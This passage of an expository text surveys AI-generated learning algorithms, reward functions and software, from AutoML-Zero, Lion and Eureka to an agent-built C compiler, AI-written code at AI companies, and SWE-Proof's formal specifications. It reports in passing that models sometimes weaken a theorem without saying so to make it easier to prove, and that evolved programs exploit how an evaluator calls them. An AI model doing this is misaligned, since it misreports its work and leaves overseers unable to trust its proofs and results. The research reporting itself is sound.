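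Short programs can still be hard to understand. In the mathematical tasks, the number of numerical constants grew to 1.7 times the original, faster than the code itself, and a constant tuned for a score comes with no explanation of its value. EoH's best bin-packing heuristic is a single scoring function, but it combines the remaining capacities with their square roots and exponentials. An engineer could read every line of it without being able to predict when it will do worse than best fit. Two of the seven programs that Bhan and colleagues printed are easy to read, but they do little more than output a finished grid, so they contain no method for other sizes.

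## Eureka and AutoML-Zero: generating the parts of a learning system

AlphaEvolve's kernel made Gemini's training faster, but people still chose the form of the network, wrote the rule that adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) and decided which results counted as good. Several research groups have tried to generate these parts too. Some produced a short program, and others produced another neural network, which is much harder to check.

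### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to evolve entire learning algorithms from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. It deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

Each candidate program has three functions. Setup fills in starting values, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn uses the correct answer to adjust the stored numbers. The evaluator alternates Predict and Learn on training examples, then runs Predict alone on new examples and scores the answers. All three functions start empty. In each cycle, the search deletes the oldest program, picks a few others at random, copies the best of them and usually makes one random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction.

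Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Only about one random program in ten million matched the standard method for fitting a simple linear relationship, even when the program's length was fixed and only the necessary operations were allowed. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem, and random search found no good programs for nonlinear problems. AutoML-Zero used tiny tasks so that each processor core could test thousands of programs per second.

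In one AutoML-Zero experiment, a small neural network with random weights supplied the correct answers. When the search used a single task, the evolved program contained that network's weights, so it answered correctly without learning anything. With 100 tasks, each with different weights, containing one network's weights was no longer enough, and evolution produced a version of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error.

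Real and colleagues also ran the search on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, using two classes of object at a time. The best program from 20 runs classified 84.1% of new images correctly. A handwritten two-layer network reached 82.2% and a linear method 77.7%, both after tuning with as much computation as the evolved program had used. These were modest baselines, because the search space could not express convolution, an operation that the best image models relied on.

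To understand the evolved code, Real and colleagues first removed redundant instructions automatically. They then deleted pieces of code, or inserted them into simpler programs, to see what each one did, much as biologists study genes. Some programs computed a setting from unrelated quantities that happened to give a good value on the search tasks. The group had to find these lines and replace them with adjustable constants.

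The best program also used a trick that is easy to miss. At the end of Predict, it replaced its weights with the sum of all the weights it had used so far, and at the start of Learn it restored them. The two functions alternated during training, so the change had no effect. Learn never ran during testing, so the summed weights stayed in place, which improved accuracy. A reader has to know the order in which the evaluator calls the two functions to understand either one.

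Even a readable line of code may have no known explanation. When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from the average of the weights, while none of the 30 control runs did. Real and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

### The Lion optimiser

An optimiser is the part of a training program that decides how much to change each weight. It uses the gradient, which measures how the error changes as the weight increases. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used a similar evolutionary search to find a better optimiser. The search started from AdamW, the usual choice for large networks, and could use 45 mathematical functions. It ran on many Google AI chips and took about 3,000 chip-days in total.

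The result was Lion, short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum". For each weight w, it stores one extra number, the momentum m, which is a running average of past gradients. Given the current gradient g, each training step calculates

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

Here η is the learning rate, and λ controls a gentle pull of each weight towards zero. The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, so apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount. Suppose m is 0.5 and g is −2. Then c is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, and Lion lowers the weight by η. The latest gradient alone would have raised the weight, but the average of earlier gradients outweighs it. The new momentum is 0.495 − 0.02 = 0.475.

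The search did not produce this tidy version. About 70% of the statements in evolved programs typically had no effect on the output, and an automatic analysis removed them. That left 12 statements, which Chen and colleagues reduced to six:

| Evolved code | Their change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stores cosh(update) in m | Deleted it | The next step overwrites m before using it |
| Divides m by √(m²) | Replaced it with sign(m) | The two are equal unless m is 0 |
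| Applies clip and arcsin to the gradient | Deleted both | Quality did not drop in tests |
| Blends gradients twice, with factors 0.899 and 1.109 | Merged them into one blend with factor 0.99 | Algebra, with rounded factors |

People could do this because the program is a short list of assignments with no loops, built from functions whose properties they already knew. A refinement must preserve meaning. Only the first two changes do, and the second does so except at zero. Deleting clip and arcsin changes the algorithm, and only experiments justified it. The rounding also changes the algorithm, because the original factors multiply to 0.997, so old gradients fade about three times as fast in the published Lion as in the program the search found. A proof about one program would not automatically apply to the other.

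Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which stores two extra numbers per weight. Chen and colleagues trained an image model with Lion on 8 chips, while AdamW needed at least 16. The model scored 77.4% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, when trained with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW. Google also used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But in Chen and colleagues' largest language-modelling experiment, Lion predicted text no better than the optimiser they compared it with, although the models trained with Lion did slightly better on other tasks.

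The search used tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger. In many runs, scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on larger ones had begun to fall. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, describes Lion as easy to analyse but warns that discovered optimisers need especially careful testing at different model sizes. Lion's three formulas show how it changes one weight, but not whether it will train a model with a billion weights well.

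### Eureka's reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function scores what an agent does, and the agent learns to raise its score. A robot hand rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance, so engineers add smaller rewards for getting closer. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

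Eureka has GPT-4 write these functions. A person supplies a sentence or two describing the task, the simulator's code without its reward function, and a fitness function F that measures success. Eureka then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. The simulator trains a separate control program, called a policy, with each reward function that runs.
3. F scores the trained policies.
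4. Eureka gives GPT-4 the best reward function, along with figures showing how F and each component of the reward changed during training, and asks for improvements.

GPT-4 uses the figures to decide which component to fix. If a component barely changes during training, for example, the policy may not be learning from it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only F, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. They ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidate rewards, for a total of 400. Two rounds of 16 also worked better than a single batch of 32, so revision helped more here than extra sampling.

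Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the experts who had designed the tasks, using 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. They reported that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could choose among hundreds of candidate rewards using F, the same measure used in the comparison, and the experts may have tried far fewer.

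Eureka also produced rewards for teaching a simulated hand to spin a pen, which no one had managed with handwritten rewards. People split the training into two stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions and then learned the spinning sequence. Without the first stage, it could not complete a single spin.

### Checking the generated rewards

Ma and colleagues checked rewards mainly by training policies with them and measuring F. They did not prove anything about the code, but they printed some of it. One reward, for turning an object to a target position, amounts to

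0.5 exp(−30a) + 0.3 min(1, exp(−10d)) − 0.2P,

where a is the error in the object's orientation, d is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and P is a penalty for turning too fast. In an earlier draft, the second term was just d, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. The revision fixed that mistake but added the penalty, which has a similar one. When the turning speed v is above 0.5,

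P = exp(−5(v − 0.5)).

The penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks as the object turns faster. It is about 0.12 points per step at a speed of 0.6, but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. A policy could therefore avoid most of the penalty by far exceeding the limit. An engineer can find this error by reading one line. It would show up in F only if it made the hand worse at the task, and perhaps not even then, because another candidate might just score higher.

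F can also leave out something that people want. Ma and colleagues had Eureka teach a simulated humanoid to run, once using F and once using a person's written comments on how it moved. They showed videos of both to 20 people who had not worked on the project. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait, qualities that F did not measure.

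### A learning rule that is a neural network

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind generated a different part of reinforcement learning, the rule by which an agent learns from its rewards. They published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Researchers normally write such a rule as equations that specify what the agent should predict, such as how much reward an action will eventually bring, and how it should correct its predictions and choices. In DiscoRL, each agent also makes additional predictions with no fixed meaning, and a separate neural network, the meta-network, determines how the agent corrects its predictions and choices.

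The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it teaches the agents nothing useful. Many agents learn from it at the same time, each in its own game. The system estimates how small changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, adjusts it to improve that performance, and repeats the process. After training on 57 Atari games, the meta-network could also teach new agents to play games that were not in its training set. It outperformed many handwritten rules, and training it on more varied games improved it further.

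Like AutoML-Zero and Lion, DiscoRL replaced design work that people used to do. Oh and colleagues released the meta-network's weights and training code, so anyone can run DiscoRL and measure how well it works. But its rule is not a short program, like Lion's three formulas, that anyone could simplify or compare with a specification, so the researchers had to study it by experiment. They found, for example, that some of the rule's predictions anticipate large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices will be.

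A network has some advantages as a learning rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several ways of generating such rules and finds that symbolic methods scale poorly when a rule has many inputs or needs memory. For many systems, it recommends trying language models, which can write a rule directly as code. According to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind has done this with AlphaEvolve for games in which players have hidden information. One of the resulting rules, a new variant of a method that reduces an agent's regret over past choices, beat the best existing methods.

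### Generated research code at AI companies

By 2026, language models were writing much more of the ordinary code around these algorithms, such as programs that prepare data, run experiments and analyse results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Any code that Anthropic's models write to train their successors is self-written code.

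An eightfold increase in code produces a smaller increase in research, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Generated code is often longer, as Planware's was, and in that case the true gain would be smaller. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

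METR also examined Anthropic's progress directly. Over 11 weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

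The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration. The unreleased models METR examined make a single jump much less plausible.

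Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR still considered the evidence strong enough to question the company's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

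These figures are good evidence that AI now does a substantial part of building AI. They don't measure how much of the generated code people read or how many mistakes remain in it. Models can improve quickly even if their training code contains errors, because researchers keep whatever raises the scores.

### A correct training program and a well-behaved network

Suppose a company did verify its training code. Let T be the training program, D the data and s the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Training produces the weights

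θ = T(D, s).

Verification can show that, for all D and s, these are exactly the weights the written algorithm prescribes. For Lion, the three formulas above fully specify one training step. Proving that a program follows them would be fairly easy for exact numbers and harder for the rounded numbers that computers use.

But users care about the trained network N, and want something like

∀x Good(x, N(θ, x)),

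meaning that the network's response to every input x is acceptable. The theorem about T does not imply this. If someone swaps the labels on all the pictures of cats and dogs, a correct training program will correctly produce a network that calls cats dogs.

Even with accurate data and a correct reward function, an agent can learn the wrong thing. Segerie and Gédéon's *Constructability*, which proposes replacing trained networks with readable code, mentions a system that learns "go to the right" instead of "target the coin". If every training level has the coin at its right-hand end, both policies earn the same reward. Proving that the reward function detects the coin correctly doesn't show which policy the agent learned. The difference appears only when someone moves the coin.

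An incorrect training program can also produce a good network. The backpropagation code that AutoML-Zero evolved calculates the adjustments to the first layer of weights correctly but only approximates those to the second. For the second layer, it uses whether each neuron is active but ignores how active it is. A verifier with the specification "Learn follows the gradient" would reject this program, although it learned its tasks well. Training can compensate for errors in the training code, which makes them hard to find by testing the network.

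Proofs are more useful for parts whose requirements can all be defined precisely. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication kernel only has to return the right product quickly, so a proof that the product is right and a timing test cover nearly everything its users need. The same is true of code that keeps test examples out of the training data.

The obstacle to generating the whole network is writing its specification. CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 pixels square, but about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such pictures are possible, and nobody can write a formula that determines which of them show a dog.

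## A C compiler written by coding agents from prose and tests

For decades, people have known in detail what a C compiler should do. A written standard describes what C programs mean, and several good compilers already exist. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, chose this task to test how much software a team of coding agents could build without step-by-step guidance. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands, so it can test its own code and try again. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust that could compile Linux.

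### What Carlini supplied

Carlini gave the agents a short description of the compiler. He asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that would be compatible with GCC (the standard open-source C compiler), compile the Linux kernel and support several types of processor. He left the details to the agents, except for a few design choices, such as an internal form of the program in which each variable gets its value only once, which makes optimisation easier.

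He spent most of his effort on tests and feedback. He found good test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. He wrote that these checks had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added an automatic check that stopped such changes.

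He also had to adapt the tests to the agents. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when a change had broken something. Different agents ran different samples, which together covered all the tests.

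### How the agents divided the work

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and none was in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' and deleted the file. A new session then began with no memory of the last, so the agents had to keep notes on their progress and failed approaches.

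Carlini gave some agents special jobs. One merged duplicate code, because language models often write new versions of functions that already exist. Others worked on speed, documentation or the overall design.

This arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

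Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A kernel can combine files compiled by GCC with files compiled by the new compiler, so a script compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the script switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again. If one of 64 suspect files is miscompiled, halving the suspects each time finds it in six steps. Different agents could now find and fix bugs in different files.

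Some failures appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair. For example, the code from each file might use slightly too much of a limited area of memory, which would cause a failure only when one file's code called the other's. Finding these pairs required another search.

GCC served the same purpose here as the slow reference program in Sketch. But Sketch's solver can check every input up to a bound, while a working kernel shows only that the compiler compiled that code well enough for the kernel to run.

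### What the agents produced

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens (pieces of text) and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. That is about 20 cents and 1,400 written tokens per line of the compiler. A line of code usually takes about a dozen tokens, so roughly 99% of what the agents wrote was reasoning, commands, notes and code they later replaced. The cost covers only the use of the model, not Carlini's time or the work that went into the test suites.

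The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's own "torture tests". Carlini also listed what did not work:

- Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on x86 processors, which most PCs use. The new compiler's version was over 60 KB, and the limit is 32 KB, so the compiler calls GCC for this part.
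- The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. His demonstration used GCC's instead.
- Some projects did not compile.
- With all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all of its optimisations off.
- The Rust code was reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.

He tried hard to remove these limitations, but fixes kept breaking other features, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. Those limits were moving quickly, since the previous version, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could compile any large real project. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and thought that design and stewardship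 become more important when AI automates the implementation.

A 1% failure rate matters more in a compiler than in most programs, because a fault in the compiler can cause faults in everything it compiles. CompCert, an earlier C compiler, meets a higher standard because it comes with a proof in Rocq that compiling a program preserves its meaning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. It also reports that Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof for one stage of another compiler in about four days, by adapting an existing proof of a related stage. A proof for a generated compiler may therefore take much less human work than CompCert's did, though nobody wrote one for Carlini's.

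### Why a compiler is a favourable case

Unlike most programs, a C compiler has a written standard, decades of tests and another implementation to compare it with. The standard specifies what most C programs should do, so an agent rarely has to guess what its user wants. The standard leaves the behaviour of some faulty programs undefined, so two correct compilers may give different results for them, but tests can avoid those cases. The agents had no internet access, but the model's training data almost certainly included the source code of open-source C compilers.

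A new C compiler is also less useful because GCC already exists. People who have a program that gives the right answer for every input seldom need another, unless they want it to be faster or in a different language. That fits another of Lattner's points in Willison's summary, that AI is taking over much of the work of rewriting and translating software. Most programmers, however, start with only a few sentences about what a customer wants, and somebody then has to judge whether the code does it.

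### From writing code to reviewing it

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. It used records for 802 developers and based its main estimates on the 564 active for at least three months. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

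AI may not have caused all of this. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest reached all developers at once, and they couldn't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain from adopting AI was about 44% in newer repositories and about 12% in those from before 2022, though the latter was not statistically significant.

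The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many to read, so the company turned to automatic reviewers.

| Pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

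These shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests without a written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled. Some of the effort saved in writing code went into reviewing it, and machines took over some of the reviewing.

Other companies had similar trouble. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined 718 firms and found that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after firms adopted coding agents. He et al. also found that pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get through review, but did not need more rounds.

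Open-source projects may review generated code less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in repositories run by AI developers and other large organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests not written by AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from a few prolific contributors.

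AI tools also increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers using autocomplete and both local and remote agents wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, which are versions packaged for users.

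Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of code, H is human effort and Y is the output. All three start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output still rises by only 26%.

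They also found more new apps in four online marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies write for internal use, so they provide little evidence about AI companies' own training code.

### How much code AI writes at AI companies

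According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. People typed only some of the remaining production lines, because other automatic tools produced the rest.

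Anthropic later disclosed in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). "Contributions" may not mean the same as lines of production code, so part of the apparent rise could come from a change in what was counted.

Google's *Cloud Next ’26* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. It says that engineers approve this code, but doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to lines or changes, or how much AI help makes code count as AI-generated.

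The reported share of code written by AI can vary widely with how it is defined. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier claim of 90% was true of some teams, but that the average for merged lines across the company was more like 50%. Claims of 100% are often about individuals. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026), the head of Anthropic's Claude Code describes only his own work.

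None of these figures measures the share of the work that AI does. Claude wrote every line of Carlini's compiler, but a line count leaves out his months of experience with earlier models on the same task, his decisions about testing, and GCC's contribution.

### Defects in generated code

*AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the security company Veracode in which generated code passed security checks only 55% of the time. That is a poor result for code that goes straight into use. But without a figure for people doing the same tasks, we can't conclude that generated code is less secure than handwritten code, and models have improved since the report.

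He and colleagues looked for signs of lower quality after the rise in output. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to add a feature to the same repository as to fix a bug there. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about security holes and design problems, which can go unnoticed for years.

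They also estimated that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, which could be a warning. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones in generated code, and the company's data could not separate the two. Even if each change is as reliable as before, tripling the number of changes will about triple the number of defects.

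Research also conflicts on whether generated code is harder to maintain. He and colleagues cite work that found lasting increases in complexity after open-source projects adopted the coding tool Cursor, but also a controlled experiment, *Echoes of AI*, in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. At Anthropic, many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree.

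### When code and tests share a mistake

Tests are less useful if the same model also writes the code, because it can misread the requirement in the same way both times. For example, dividing −7 by 2 gives −3 in C, which drops the fraction, but Python's whole-number division rounds down and gives −4. A model that confuses the two rules could write a compiler that returns −4 and a test that expects −4. The test would pass, but comparing the result with GCC's would expose the mistake.

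The chance of missing an error this way is

P(code is wrong) × P(test has the same error, given that the code is wrong).

Suppose a model misreads 5% of requirements. If someone else writes the tests and repeats one in 20 of those misreadings, 0.25% of requirements end up with wrong code and a passing test. If the model writes its own tests and repeats 12 in 20, 3% do. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that more tests help little if they all repeat the same misreading.

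Carlini avoided much of this problem because people had written the main test suites and GCC was developed separately. The company that He and colleagues studied had less protection. By the end, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and AI reviewed 84% of all pull requests. He and colleagues did not measure how often the writer and the reviewer missed the same fault, so the 84% figure can't be used to work out how much safety the automatic reviews added.

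Anthropic found that if Claude had automatically reviewed every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which would make it a useful addition to human review. But Anthropic describes these bugs as mistakes that its engineers missed in code they wrote. The result may not apply to code written by Claude, because the reviewer is then more likely to share the author's misunderstanding. The same concern applies to Anthropic's report that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, because another copy of Claude judged their success.

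A team can reduce the risk by having someone write the tests from the original request without seeing the code, or by having a different model write them, though models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes. Researchers have also begun to use proofs to check code changes that pass all their tests. But if the model also writes the specification, it can repeat a misreading there, and the proof won't catch it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, without mentioning the change, so a person has to check that the theorem still expresses what they wanted to prove.

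## SWE-Proof: what tests miss and why specifications are hard to write

A coding agent that misreads a request can repeat the mistake in its own tests. A correct formal specification would expose the error, but ordinary software rarely has one. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a specification helps with real bugs and whether a language model can write it.

SWE-Proof uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as resolving the issue if it passes tests that the agent never sees. The correct patches are mostly small, with a median of four lines added and two removed.

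People had supplied the issues, tests and correct patches. In a pipeline called BenchProofer, language models then wrote a formal specification, a reference implementation and a proof for every issue. These models could see the correct patch and the hidden tests, but the agents that Ma and colleagues later evaluated could not.

### From a bug report to a proof

One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user reported that the axis did not stretch to fit a certain style of histogram, so part of the plot was cut off. Matplotlib was calculating the plot's bounds from a simplified outline that left out some points. For example, if the outline runs through (0, 0), (1, 9) and (2, 4) and simplification drops the middle point, the axis ends at 4 although the histogram reaches 9.

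The specification covers a function that takes a list of points, verts, and returns four bounds. It may return no bounds only if the list is empty. Otherwise every point v must lie inside the box:

xmin ≤ v.x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ v.y ≤ ymax.

Each side must also have a point exactly on it, so some point d must have d.y = ymax, and likewise for the other three bounds. The first condition rules out an axis that ends at 4, but alone it would allow an axis that ends at 1,000 and squashes the histogram into a thin strip, which the second condition prevents.

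The corrected code gets its points from an existing function that the patch leaves alone. Verifying every function that new code calls, and every function those call in turn, would soon overwhelm a verifier. BenchProofer therefore describes unchanged functions with axioms, which are statements that the proof assumes. The axiom here is

sampledVertices(verts, false) = verts,

meaning that with simplification switched off, the function returns all the points in order.

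The reference implementation, written in Lean, calls this function with simplification off. It starts with a box around the first point and widens the box for each point that falls outside. The proof uses the axiom to replace the returned points with verts, and then has to show that the loop finds the right box. It can do this with the invariant that after k points, the box contains all k and touches one of them on each side. This is true of a single point. When the code widens the box, it moves a side exactly as far as the new point, so the invariant still holds. After the last point, the invariant is the same as the specification. The proof would fail with simplification on, because the axiom does not cover which points the function returns in that case.

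None of this Lean code runs in Matplotlib. A separate Python patch makes the same change there.

Ma and colleagues built a separate version of each issue for each of three verifiers. In Lean, an agent writes the proof, while Velvet (a language embedded in Lean) and Nagini (a verifier for annotated Python) rely on automatic solvers. As a control, they had models write each specification in structured English, with sentence patterns such as "WHEN … THEN … SHALL".

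### Specifications that are too strong or too weak

A specification is too strong if correct code cannot meet it, and too weak if wrong code can. BenchProofer accepted an issue's specification only after it had passed a series of checks, including these:

| Check | Required result | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the old, buggy code | It fails | The specification does not cover the bug |
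| Make small changes to the reference code and verify again | At least 80% of the changed versions fail | The specification leaves too much open |
| Verify correct code written in a different way | It passes | The specification is too strong |
| Verify wrong code that an auditor designed to pass | It fails | The specification is too weak |
| Run the real unchanged function on many inputs | It behaves as the axiom states | The proof rests on a false assumption |
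| Compare the reference code with the patched Python, usually on at least 100,000 inputs | The results agree | The proof is about a different program |

The auditors are language models instructed to break the specification. An auditor must produce a program or an input, not just an opinion, and the verifier or the real code then determines whether the attack worked.

One Django issue shows why this is necessary. After deleting an object from the database, Django sometimes left the object's old identifier in memory. The fix is a single line that clears it. An early specification of this line accepted two wrong programs. Both looked up deletion counts in the database, which in practice would require an extra query and fail the hidden tests. Banning only those two programs would still have allowed similar ones, so BenchProofer's agents rewrote the specification to make the counts inaccessible.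 Auditors then tried 20 more programs, and the specification accepted one, which cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. When converted to a Python patch, this program passed all the tests, so accepting it was correct.

Checking the specifications took far more computing time than checking the proofs. Across this benchmark and a second one, verifying every accepted specification took 8.4 hours of prover time, while running the auditors' collections of correct and incorrect programs took 87 hours.

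### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the issue and the repository, and it resolved 85.0% of the issues. An auditor then looked for inputs on which each successful patch misbehaved. A counterexample counted only if a new test failed on the agent's patch and passed on the correct one. After this audit, 58.2% of the issues still had an acceptable patch.

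The "quarter" in the paper's summary is this 26.8-point difference, measured as a share of all 500 issues. Of the 425 patches that had passed every hidden test, the audit overturned 134, or nearly a third. That share is plausible, because a similar audit of patches that Opus 4.8 wrote alongside its own English requirements overturned 29% or 32% (the paper gives both figures). However, one appendix describes the run that overturned the 134 patches as not yet made, although the main results include it.

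The audit may overstate how wrong some of these patches are, because it treats the maintainers' fix as the standard. A patch that differs from that fix in an unusual case might still suit the person who reported the bug. The auditors had to discard counterexamples that tested something the issue did not require, but deciding what an issue requires also takes judgment.

### Supplied and self-written specifications

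The next experiments varied what the agent received. Where the table gives a range, it covers the three verifiers.

| Given in addition to the issue and repository | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write a specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |
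| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

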